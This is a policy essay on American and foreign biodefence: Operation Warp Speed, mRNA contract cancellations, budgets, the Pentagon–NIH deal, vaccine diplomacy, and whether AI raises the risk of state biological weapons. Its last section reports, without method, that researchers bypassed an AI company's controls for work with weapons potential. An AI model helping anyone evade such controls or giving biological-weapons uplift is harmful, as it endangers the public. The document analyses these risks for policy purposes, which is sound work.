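On 15 May 2020 the Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint programme of HHS and the Pentagon. It aimed to have 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive, led the scientific work, and General Gustave Perna, who had run the army's supply command, was chief operating officer. The health news site STAT reported that about 60 of the roughly 90 leaders on the programme's organisation chart came from the Defense Department.

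Most of the money came through BARDA. The Congressional Budget Office counted about $19 billion for vaccines by March 2021. Army contracting officers handled many of the deals, including one in July 2020 to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised them. The government paid several other companies to start production before their trials finished, and accepted that it would lose the money if a vaccine failed.

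According to the US Government Accountability Office, army engineers oversaw construction at vaccine plants, defence officials helped foreign technicians get visas, and 16 Defense Department staff did quality control at two sites. Officials also used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to give vaccine makers priority for scarce materials.

Perna's staff planned and tracked shipments, but private companies carried the vaccine, and pharmacies, hospitals and state health departments gave the injections. Regulators authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December 2020, and the first American outside a trial received it three days later. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of the month. By 30 December they had distributed about 12.4 million doses, but only 2.8 million people had received one. By the end of January, companies had released 63.7 million doses,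 about a fifth of the original goal.

Most of the December delay came after the vaccine had reached the states. State health officials had asked for $8.4 billion to prepare their vaccination campaigns, but the CDC had given them about $340 million. Congress approved a sum close to their request only in the last week of December. The programme shows that military planners can speed up production and delivery, but the government had been slow to fund the local clinics they worked alongside.

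### The mRNA cancellations of 2025

Two of the vaccines that Operation Warp Speed bought use messenger RNA (mRNA), genetic instructions from which the body makes a harmless piece of a virus. A manufacturer can quickly adapt such a vaccine to a new virus by changing the instructions. This made mRNA attractive to people preparing for an attack with an unfamiliar disease.

In January 2025 the Biden administration added $590 million to an award to Moderna for an mRNA vaccine against bird flu. HHS cancelled the award in May. On 5 August Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. He said the vaccines did not protect effectively against upper respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza. A few contracts in their final stages continued. The changes also affected projects that BARDA ran with the Pentagon's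 chemical and biological defence programme.

Chris Meekins, a preparedness official at HHS in the first Trump administration, called the decision a "national security vulnerability". He argued that the ability to make new vaccines quickly helped to deter other countries from using some biological agents. His point about speed is stronger than his claim about deterrence, which is hard to test, like all claims about deterrence by denial. The mRNA vaccines often failed to stop people catching COVID-19, as Kennedy said, but they greatly reduced severe illness and death, which would matter most after an attack.

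HHS continued to support other pandemic vaccines. In May 2025 it had announced Generation Gold Standard, a $500 million programme based on chemically inactivated whole viruses. Manufacturers have used this approach for decades, but they have to grow the virus first, which takes time in an emergency. Private and foreign work on mRNA also continued after the cancellations. In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, agreed to provide up to $54.3 million for the late-stage trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine. The United States mainly gave up influence over the technology and an early claim on its products.

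The decision matters less for anthrax and plague, two of the best-known biological weapons, because both are bacterial diseases and no regulator has yet approved an mRNA vaccine against a bacterium.

### Budgets for 2026 and 2027

Budget documents give a mixed picture of what has happened since. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* for ASPR, the HHS agency that runs BARDA and the stockpile.

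| Programme | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 |
| Project BioShield | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308 | 308 | 308 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 938 |
| Pandemic preparedness and biodefence | 10 | 10 | 327 |

The 2027 column shows the White House's request, which Congress can change. The request would cut BARDA's funding by 38 per cent, and the combined funding for BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile by $582 million. It would also add $317 million for pandemic preparedness and biodefence and create a new $290 million budget line for management. The table does not adjust for transfers between programmes, so part of the apparent cut may be money moved from one programme to another.

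For 2027, the White House requested about $1.4 billion for BARDA and BioShield together, roughly a tenth of what the government's own planners say BARDA alone needs. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare* reports that the planners put BARDA's needs at $13.7 billion for that year and $33.2 billion over three years. Those figures come from ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget*, published in July 2026, which estimates needs but does not commit the president to requesting the money. Agencies have an incentive to make such estimates generous, but a gap this large is hard to explain by that alone.

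### The Pentagon's agreement with the National Institutes of Health

In September 2026, members of Congress learned that the Pentagon had made a deal with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The Pentagon then released the text on the Friday before a holiday weekend and confirmed that officials had signed it about a month earlier, according to Ars Technica's *NIH to use part of its budget* (2026). Robert Kadlec, who had run the federal health preparedness office (ASPR) during Operation Warp Speed, signed for the Pentagon.

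NIH's *Interagency Agreement* (2026) lets NIH send money to Kadlec's office, which will award contracts for medical countermeasures against pandemic influenza, new infectious diseases, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The agreement repeatedly names drugs, diagnostic tests and protective equipment but never mentions vaccines, although it allows "other medical countermeasures". NIH makes the final decision on requirements for civilian products, and the Pentagon does so for products designed for soldiers. The agreement lasts until 30 September 2036, but either side can leave with 180 days' notice.

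The agreement does not itself commit any money. NIH would have to place a separate order for each project and transfer the funds before the Pentagon signed a contract. Mauroni cites press reports that the two sides first discussed $1.9 billion and later reduced the amount to $700 million. The second figure would be about a tenth of the annual budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that would pay.

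Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, demanded that the administration end the agreement immediately. In the committee Democrats' *Defense Officials Attempt to Raid NIH Funds to Cover Department of Defense* (2026), she says that Congress provided the money for research on diseases such as HIV, malaria and tuberculosis, and links the deal to the cost of the war with Iran. The agreement does not let the Pentagon spend NIH's money on military operations, but the money could pay for research that the Pentagon would otherwise have to fund itself.

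CIDRAP's *Lawmakers criticize deal that would send NIH funds to Department of Defense* reports that NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, denied that the deal took money away from research and said all the work would be "100% aligned with our public health mission". That is hard to reconcile with his agency's other decisions. According to Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*, NIAID was told to drop that phrase. Ars Technica notes that the agreement covers work NIH's current leaders had explicitly rejected.

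Mauroni, who usually wants the Pentagon to focus on deliberate attacks, sees no need for the deal. The Pentagon and HHS had already agreed to coordinate their research on countermeasures, and HHS can fund work on pandemic influenza itself. He suspects that the Pentagon's programme needed money and that the administration wanted to weaken NIH. He has no direct evidence of either motive, but the secrecy makes his request for a congressional investigation reasonable.

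### Rebuilding at the White House

Under President Biden, as many as 30 White House staff worked on biological security. After Trump returned to office, that number fell sharply, and at times nobody there worked only on biological security, according to former officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). Temporary replacements included a junior fellow without a security clearance and two CIA employees with little knowledge of the field.

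The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which had 15 staff at its peak in 2024, had none from mid-2025. In July 2026, with Ebola spreading in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the White House put Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, in charge of the office. Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola outbreak, returned to the National Security Council. Former officials told NOTUS that both were well qualified but that two people could not do the job (*The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*).

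The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* is less critical of the reorganisation. It argues that the separate pandemic office had split related work and that moving its functions into the National Security Council made sense. It still calls for more staff, with the national security adviser in charge, and a replacement for the 2022 national biodefence strategy.

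On 28 July 2026, the administration also published a policy that bans federal support for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful, as announced in HHS's *Trump Administration Releases New Government-Wide Policy to End Dangerous High-Risk Research* (2026). On 5 November it released a policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which Trump had asked for by August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. These policies may make an outbreak less likely, but they don't fund vaccines.

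### The European Union, Britain and China

EU members run their own health systems and armed forces, so the European Commission has approached vaccine supply mainly as a buyer. In the first months of COVID-19, members competed for supplies and some blocked exports of masks to one another. A year later the EU was restricting vaccine exports, and in March 2021 Italy stopped a shipment of about 250,000 doses to Australia.

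The European Commission created the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) in September 2021, with about €6 billion for 2022 to 2027. HERA is a civilian department of the Commission and has no military staff comparable to Operation Warp Speed's. It stockpiles medicines and pays companies to keep factories ready. Under contracts signed in 2023, the EU can spend up to €160 million a year to reserve capacity for 325 million vaccine doses a year in an emergency.

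In July 2025 the European Commission published a medical countermeasures strategy. Its priorities include viruses that could cause a pandemic, drug-resistant infections, and threats linked to armed conflict, such as biological weapons. The reserved factories are already under contract, but much of the strategy, such as a scheme to develop new countermeasures faster, was still a plan when the Commission announced it and depended on later budgets and member states' cooperation.

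Britain's Biological Security Strategy of June 2023, overseen by the Cabinet Office, aims to make the country resilient to natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks by 2030. The government said that about £1.5 billion a year supported this work, but most of that was existing spending by several departments. To manufacture vaccines, Britain relies heavily on a ten-year partnership with Moderna, whose plant at Harwell could make up to 250 million doses a year in a pandemic. The government has a contract for emergency supplies, but it has less direct control over a factory because in 2022 it sold a partly built public vaccine centre on the same site to a private company.

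Chinese law gives security officials a more central role. The Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, calls biosecurity an important part of national security and puts the country's top national security body in charge of policy. It covers epidemics, laboratories, genetic data and biological weapons. A 2019 vaccine law describes vaccines as strategic products. People's Liberation Army scientists developed a COVID-19 vaccine with the company CanSino, and the armed forces approved it for their own use in June 2020, before the main trial had begun.

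China controlled its vaccine production, but uptake of boosters among its oldest people remained low. By late November 2022, just before the government abandoned its strict COVID-19 restrictions, only about 40 per cent of people over 80 had received one. Regulators had also never approved a foreign mRNA vaccine for general use on the mainland.

China's role as a manufacturer worries other governments. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point to its growing dominance in drug ingredients. A country at war with the main supplier of its antibiotic ingredients could run short of ordinary antibiotics, and a vaccine stockpile would offer little protection against this.

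### Vaccines as influence

Russia registered the world's first COVID-19 vaccine in August 2020, before large trials had started, and named it Sputnik V after the first satellite. Its sovereign wealth fund marketed the vaccine abroad, and dozens of countries approved it, but production could not keep up, and Argentina complained in 2021 about missing second doses. In Slovakia, Prime Minister Igor Matovič secretly arranged to buy two million doses. The deal split his coalition and led to his resignation in March 2021, after only 200,000 doses had arrived. Russia may have gained from the quarrel, but the vaccine did little to improve its standing in Slovakia.

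By its own count, China supplied about two billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine to more than 100 countries. It sold most of the doses. India exported about 66 million doses in early 2021, partly to compete with China for influence among India's neighbours, but stopped when its own epidemic worsened. The United States kept nearly all its early supply at home and began large donations only in mid-2021.

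Some evidence suggests that supplying vaccines improves a country's image. *Vaccine Diplomacy* (Barham et al., 2023) surveyed people in six Latin American countries and found that, among those who had been vaccinated, trust increased in the government of the country where they thought their vaccine came from. But a government may still refuse to make concessions in exchange for vaccines. Paraguay said in 2021 that intermediaries had offered it Chinese vaccines if it broke relations with Taiwan, and it did not do so.

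Governments also tried to damage confidence in rivals' vaccines. In 2021 an agency with links to Russia offered French and German influencers money to criticise the Pfizer vaccine. In June 2024 Reuters reported that the Pentagon had run a secret campaign against Chinese vaccines from spring 2020 until mid-2021. Reuters found at least 300 fake accounts on X that matched former American officials' descriptions of the campaign. Many posed as Filipinos and attacked the quality of Chinese masks, tests and the Sinovac vaccine. In Central Asia and the Middle East, the campaign told Muslims that Chinese vaccines might contain pork gelatin and so be forbidden.

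Sinovac's vaccine was less effective than the mRNA vaccines, but it reduced deaths, and for months it was the main one available in the Philippines. In June 2021 only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated. Nobody has measured how much the Pentagon's campaign against Sinovac contributed to the low vaccination rate. Doses were also scarce, and many Filipinos already distrusted vaccines after a 2017 dispute over a dengue vaccine. The Pentagon later admitted to the Philippine government that it had questioned Sinovac's safety and effectiveness, and said it had made "missteps". Whatever its effect, the campaign could only make it harder for doctors in the Philippines, a US ally, to protect their patients.

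### Whether security framing damages vaccination

Securitization means presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea in the 1990s and were wary of the practice because it removes decisions from ordinary public debate. Critics of securitizing vaccines argue that security officials bring secrecy, provoke suspicion and prioritize diseases that frighten governments over those that kill the most people.

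The best measurement of lost trust comes from Pakistan, where the CIA ran a sham vaccination drive. The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann compared children born before and after the public learned of the drive in July 2011, in districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties. They reasoned that Taliban propaganda about it would have most influence where those parties were popular. Vaccination rates fell by 12 to 20 per cent for each standard deviation of extra support. If 70 per cent of a district's children would otherwise have had a vaccine, a fall of that size would leave between 56 and 62 per cent.

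Comparing districts removes the effect of anything that changed vaccination equally across the country, but it cannot entirely rule out other changes that affected Islamist areas more, such as fighting or attacks on health workers. The estimate also combines the effect of the CIA's deception with the effect of the Taliban's use of it. Even so, the estimate is much better evidence than the number of polio cases, which rose to 306 in 2014 partly because the Taliban had banned vaccination in parts of the north-west.

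The Pakistani case is a strong argument against using health workers as cover for spies, but weaker evidence against letting an army deliver real vaccines. In the United States, the share of adults willing to take a COVID-19 vaccine fell from 72 per cent in May 2020 to 51 per cent in September, according to the Pew Research Center. Warp Speed's name and pace may have added to people's doubts, but Trump was also promising a vaccine around the time of the election, and the poll cannot show how much each contributed to the fall.

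Suspicion can also stop countries from sharing information. From early 2007 Indonesia withheld most of its bird flu samples from the World Health Organization. Its main complaint was that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. But its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, also suggested that the United States might use the samples to make biological weapons, and objected to an American naval medical laboratory in Jakarta. Scientists needed the samples to track the virus and prepare vaccines, so the dispute reduced protection for everyone, including Americans.

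### The money argument

Critics also say that security programmes take money from ordinary health needs. After the anthrax letters of 2001, NIAID received about $1.7 billion for biodefence research. In 2005 more than 700 American microbiologists protested in an open letter. They counted 497 NIAID grants since 2001 for work on bacteria considered likely weapons, up from 33 in the previous five years. Grants for other disease-causing bacteria had fallen by 27 per cent. NIH leaders replied that Congress had added the biodefence money and would not have given it to other research.

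If they were right, the scientists had lost less than they thought, because the alternative to biodefence research was nothing. This is also the best argument for treating health as a security issue, since legislators who ignore a health ministry's requests may listen when a general or an intelligence chief makes them. Congress committed ten years of BioShield money in advance, which it almost never does for public health. American advocates also appeal to security. CSIS's *A New Era in Health Security* calls health security essential to national and economic security, and predicts strong public support for its proposals. Another CSIS paper, *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, makes a single case for Congress to act on natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks.

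The response to AIDS partly supports the argument that treating a disease as a security threat attracts political attention and money. In January 2000 the UN Security Council discussed the epidemic as a threat to peace, its first meeting on a health issue. Three years later President George W. Bush proposed spending $15 billion on AIDS abroad over five years, and the resulting programme has saved millions of lives. Bush also had religious and humanitarian reasons, however, so security concerns do not fully explain the programme. The political scientist Stefan Elbe warned in 2006 that treating AIDS as a security issue could lead governments to favour soldiers and officials over other patients.

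Funding driven by fear also tends to shrink when the fear fades. Federal grants that help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002 to about $675 million in 2019, without adjusting for inflation. BioShield money can buy vaccines, but it does not pay for nurses in county clinics. When COVID-19 vaccines arrived, state and local health departments had to give most of the injections.

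The budget argument holds that defence brings health programmes money they could not get alone. The agreement between NIH and the Pentagon fits this argument poorly, because a health agency would pay for research that the Pentagon manages. The deal could still benefit patients if the Pentagon turned discoveries into usable drugs faster than NIH would have. To judge that, Congress would need to know which NIH projects lost money and what the Pentagon bought instead, but the agreement does not require either agency to publish this.

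## Whether new biology and AI make biological weapons more attractive to states

Most of what governments know about biological weapons comes from programmes that ended decades ago. Nixon's advisers rejected weapons whose effects were slow and hard to predict, and Koblentz argues against biological deterrence partly because of the same uncertainty. If genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI) could produce more reliable weapons, some of those judgements might no longer hold. But a government would still need a reason to want the weapons, and specialists disagree about whether better technology would give it one.

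### Which objections technology could remove

An early argument for concern came from Jonas Sandbrink, a researcher at Oxford, in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). He noted that the United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they did not keep well and might harm friendly troops. Iraq probably held back, he thought, because it doubted its weapons would work and feared retaliation. States might therefore find biological weapons more attractive if AI made their effects more predictable and easier to confine to a chosen area or population, though Sandbrink called many of the risks he described speculative.

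Unpredictability seems to be the objection that new technology could most easily weaken, but only part of it comes from the agent. The result of an attack also depends on the weather, how people mix, who is already immune and how quickly doctors react. Koblentz argues that governments could learn the effects only through human experiments on a massive scale, and that still applies. Cross and Carus quote a Cambridge research centre's view that AI may help with design, but that moving from a design to the physical world remains "a significant pinch point".

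Greater selectivity would reduce the danger to the attacker's own side, mainly with contagious diseases, since an attacker can already avoid much of that danger by choosing a disease that does not spread between people. Faster vaccine development could also let an attacker protect its troops in advance, but immunising an army against an unusual disease might warn the enemy and would not protect allies or neutral countries.

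Technology seems to help less with the slow action of biological weapons, because an infection still takes time to make people ill. As in 1969, this delay would matter more to a state that had to retaliate than to one that started the war.

New biology and AI could raise or lower the risk of exposure. Sandbrink says that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret limited the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, so AI that let a few people do the work of many might help a covert one. Fewer staff would also mean fewer potential defectors like Pasechnik and Alibek. But scientists who use a commercial AI service may reveal their work to the company that runs it, and better methods of tracing outbreaks would make an attack riskier.

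No laboratory advance would remove the disgrace attached to biological weapons. The BWC bans agents according to their purpose, so it covers engineered organisms as fully as natural ones. A government that made a precise, non-lethal weapon would still have to hide it or admit to breaking the treaty, even if it hoped, as Guo did, that people would see the weapon as merciful.

### How suspicion could start an arms race

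Biberman thinks new technology is overcoming many of the problems that made older biological weapons impractical. In *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, she points out that there are two main types of nuclear weapon, while genetically engineered weapons could take countless forms, so a defender would not know what to prepare for. She also worries about maximum-containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens. At least 69 are operating, under construction or planned, and a 2023 survey found that only one of the 27 countries with such laboratories had effective oversight of dual-use research.

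Her fear of a "catastrophic genetic arms race" draws on what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe. To prepare for an engineered disease, a government might study how someone could alter a pathogen. A rival that knew only that the laboratory existed could mistake the research for weapons work and start a programme of its own. If the first government discovered that programme, it would think its fears had been justified.

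Biberman also warns of a "cry wolf effect", in which repeated false accusations about laboratories make governments slow to react to a real threat. This effect would work against an arms race, because a government that no longer believes accusations has less reason to arm itself in response.

A government that suspects a rival of having biological weapons will start its own programme only if it expects to gain from it. Let s be the probability it assigns to the rival having them, V the value of having its own if the rival does, and C the drawbacks of a programme, including its expense and the political damage if others find out. Starting a programme makes sense only if sV is greater than C. Suppose C is 10. If V is 100, a probability just over 10 per cent is enough. If V is 5, the government should not start a programme even if it is certain that the rival has biological weapons.

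Biberman's argument is strongest if new technology has made V large. Cross and Carus think V is small. They say there is no evidence that states see their own biological arsenal as an effective counter to an enemy's. Vaccines would protect a state's people better, and a nuclear power can already threaten to retaliate.

### Cross and Carus's reply

Cross and Carus regard the fear of an arms race as technological determinism, the belief that technology drives governments to adopt weapons regardless of their politics, budgets and institutions. In their account, a programme begins with intent, the political will to develop or use a weapon. Leaders consider how useful the weapon would be compared with the alternatives, the threats they face, domestic and bureaucratic politics, and the damage from breaking a norm. A coup or a diplomatic crisis can change that intent without any advance in science.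 A military programme also needs money, buildings, equipment and considerable experience.

Their main historical evidence is that biology has advanced enormously since the late 1970s while the number of known programmes has fallen. If capability created intent, they argue, the number should have risen.

They also find that theories of arms races fit biological weapons badly. Before the First World War, Britain and Germany could count each other's battleships and work out how many more they needed. Countries have rarely kept large stocks of biological weapons, and the bigger programmes relied on factories that could produce agents when needed, so nobody could say with confidence which side was ahead. No country has ever treated these weapons as its most important military capability. Cross and Carus think biological weapons could at best complement nuclear weapons.

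Russia's decade of accusations against American laboratories is a partial test of whether suspicion causes arms races. If it does, the accusations should have led a state to start a biological weapons programme, but Cross and Carus find no evidence that they did.

They still expect assassinations, sabotage and attacks on crops or livestock, probably alongside cyberattacks and disinformation, and want governments to concentrate on those threats. They are sceptical about arms races and the deliberate release of a pandemic disease, which they think would serve nobody's interests except perhaps those of an apocalyptic group.

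The fall in known programmes is weaker evidence than it appears. Cross and Carus themselves say that intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect small covert programmes, because weapons research looks so much like civilian science. If AI had prompted a government to start a small programme in 2024, that programme might not be counted for years. Large programmes leave more signs, such as special military units and training exercises, but American intelligence still missed most of the Soviet programme.

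The Russian accusations are a weak test too, because most people outside Russia and its allies did not believe them. Solid evidence of a programme might have a very different effect.

The Soviet expansion of the 1970s is the best historical case for Biberman's fear. Soviet officials who assumed that the United States was cheating were competing with an American programme that no longer existed. Secrecy may prevent a race in which each side matches the other's totals, but it also makes it hard for either side to learn that the other has stopped. The later American reaction, however, favours Cross and Carus. The United States did not build new weapons when it learned how large the Soviet programme was, which suggests that it judged V to be close to zero.

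Cross and Carus also concede that capabilities, "including potential capabilities", can shape intent. By their own account, for example, scientific advisers persuaded governments to start several early programmes before anyone had a clear military use for them. An adviser excited by AI could do the same today, even if the resulting weapon proved no more useful than its predecessors.

### Possible threats and plausible ones

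Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, complain that hypothetical AI-enabled weapons dominate the headlines while Russia is using a chemical agent in Ukraine. They blame a loss of expertise in Washington. Congress ended an annual report on countering proliferation in 2013, the Pentagon closed an advisory committee on the subject in 2019, and a series of military conferences lapsed after 2023. In their view, people from other fields have filled the gap with untested scenarios, as happened after the September 2001 attacks. They want officials to rely more on data about current trends.

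This is good advice for chemical weapons, which several governments have used in recent years. But there is hardly any current use of biological weapons to study, and data on past attacks would not reveal a programme still in preparation. Arnold and Mauroni also count China's rethinking of biological warfare as a current trend. They cite Mauroni's article with Cross, whose argument itself depends heavily on what new biotechnology might make possible.

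Jason Kaelber, who uses AI in bioengineering and studies how viruses jump between species, argues in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) that AI adds to what the best scientists can do. AI tools already outperform experts at some design tasks, and scientists have grown AI-designed viruses in the laboratory. But Kaelber rejects the prediction that AI will invent a virus capable of ending civilisation. He says the tools cannot invent a virus entirely from scratch, and anyone wanting to make one still needs physical supplies. He therefore expects the near-term danger to resemble familiar ones, and thinks the most important defence is the ability to control outbreaks of known viruses.

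### Novices and states

Sandbrink distinguished large language models, the technology behind chatbots, from biological design tools, which are AI systems that learn from biological data and help scientists design proteins and other biological material. Language models mainly make existing knowledge available to more people, while design tools mainly extend what experts can do. Design tools matter more for great-power strategy because Russia and China already employ plenty of skilled biologists.

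Much of the recent evidence is about novices. In its July 2026 update, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense cites controlled trials in which AI significantly improved what people with modest scientific backgrounds could produce. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), West Point's counterterrorism journal, notes that terrorists produced only crude weapons in the years after 2001. It predicts AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens in ways that earlier militants could not.

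GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to quantify the effect of this kind of help. In its model, if AI increased the share of science graduates able to make a dangerous pathogen by ten percentage points and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 per cent to 1.0 per cent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would rise from about 1.5 per cent to nearly 10 per cent. GovAI equates the annual increase with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

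The estimate depends on how many people would want to carry out such an attack, which testing an AI model cannot measure. Participants in a March 2026 workshop at Livermore thought few would. According to *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026), they reasoned that terrorists usually want dramatic attacks that are easy to attribute, and that the apocalyptic groups that might want an epidemic are too small to produce a usable weapon, even with AI.

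This sort of model may be useful for studying lone attackers, but it is of little use for understanding governments. A government already has experts, so it does not become more likely to attack because more of its graduates could do the work. AI would change its position mainly by making those experts faster or by letting them do something they could not do before.

There is good evidence that AI makes experts faster. Kaelber says that about one in a thousand newly designed proteins bound to its intended target in 2022, and about half did by 2025. A drug company that wanted ten working designs would have had to test about 10,000 in 2022, but only about 20 in 2025. He also expects the team and budget needed to engineer a virus to keep shrinking. This helps a small team more than a large state, which could always fund many failed attempts. But it could matter to a state that had avoided such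 work because a large programme would be hard to hide.

It is less clear whether AI gives experts militarily useful abilities they previously lacked. In August 2026 the lead author of a study by RAND, an American research organisation, said that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

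### What AI does for the defender

The same tools help people who make vaccines and drugs. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center lists more efficient mRNA design and faster drug discovery among AI's benefits, and warns that AI also reduces the expertise, time and money needed to misuse biology. Kaelber thinks the cures will come before the weapons, whereas nuclear fission produced a bomb before it produced a power station.

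Participants at the Livermore workshop hoped that AI would also detect unfamiliar diseases sooner and find signs of engineering that point to an outbreak's origin. They discussed speeding up defensive uses to keep them ahead of offensive ones. Faster treatment lowers p, the attacker's chance of success, and better attribution raises q, the chance of punishment. A state might then find biological weapons less attractive even though they had become easier to make. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) also connects fast outbreak response with deterrence.

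The attacker probably has the advantage at present, according to an August 2025 RAND study reported in the blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*. One reason, according to the workshop participants, is that a pathogen can copy itself, while health workers have to give out countermeasures one person at a time.

AI cannot speed up every stage of vaccine development equally. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days in January 2020, but testing and approval took most of the rest of the year. Even if AI had designed the vaccine instantly, the public would have received it only a few days earlier. Saving more time would require faster trials, manufacturing and public acceptance. In disease surveillance, software that raised more alarms would not settle who should act on them. Buchanan and colleagues report that many existing surveillance methods failed in practice because officials did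 not know what to do with the data or who was responsible for acting on it.

### What tests and usage records can show

Developers test AI models on biological tasks and compare the results with what people can do. These tests measure capability but cannot show that anyone will use it for a weapon, as Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. It can no longer give that assurance about its newest models, and has restricted what they will do.

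Anthropic also described how scientists had used its models. In five cases, researchers in countries where it does not offer its service bypassed its controls to do work that could support weapons development. Several had links to state institutions or state funding. Anthropic separately checked 30 days of activity connected with adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential.

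These records are better evidence than a laboratory test that state-supported scientists want advanced AI for sensitive biology, but they don't show that any state has decided to build weapons. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Scientists in countries where the service is not sold have to evade its controls even for innocent work, so evasion alone is weak evidence of harmful intent. Scientists who mean no harm could still be working for a weapons program. Anthropic points out that most of Biopreparat's researchers believed their work was basic or defensive, because nobody had told them what it was for.

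Lack of ability was probably not the main obstacle for the states that worry Washington most. According to Buchanan and colleagues, the Livermore participants had little doubt that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea could already make biological weapons. They were much less sure that Russia, China and Iran intend to use them. They thought North Korea probably would use them in a major war to make up for its military inferiority, a motive much older than current AI models.

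The participants also found no good explanation for why states and terrorists have used biological weapons so rarely. They considered the taboo, weak deterrence and the appeal of other weapons. Better technology could remove the restraint if states held back because the weapons worked badly, but it would change much less if they held back because of revulsion or fear of retaliation.
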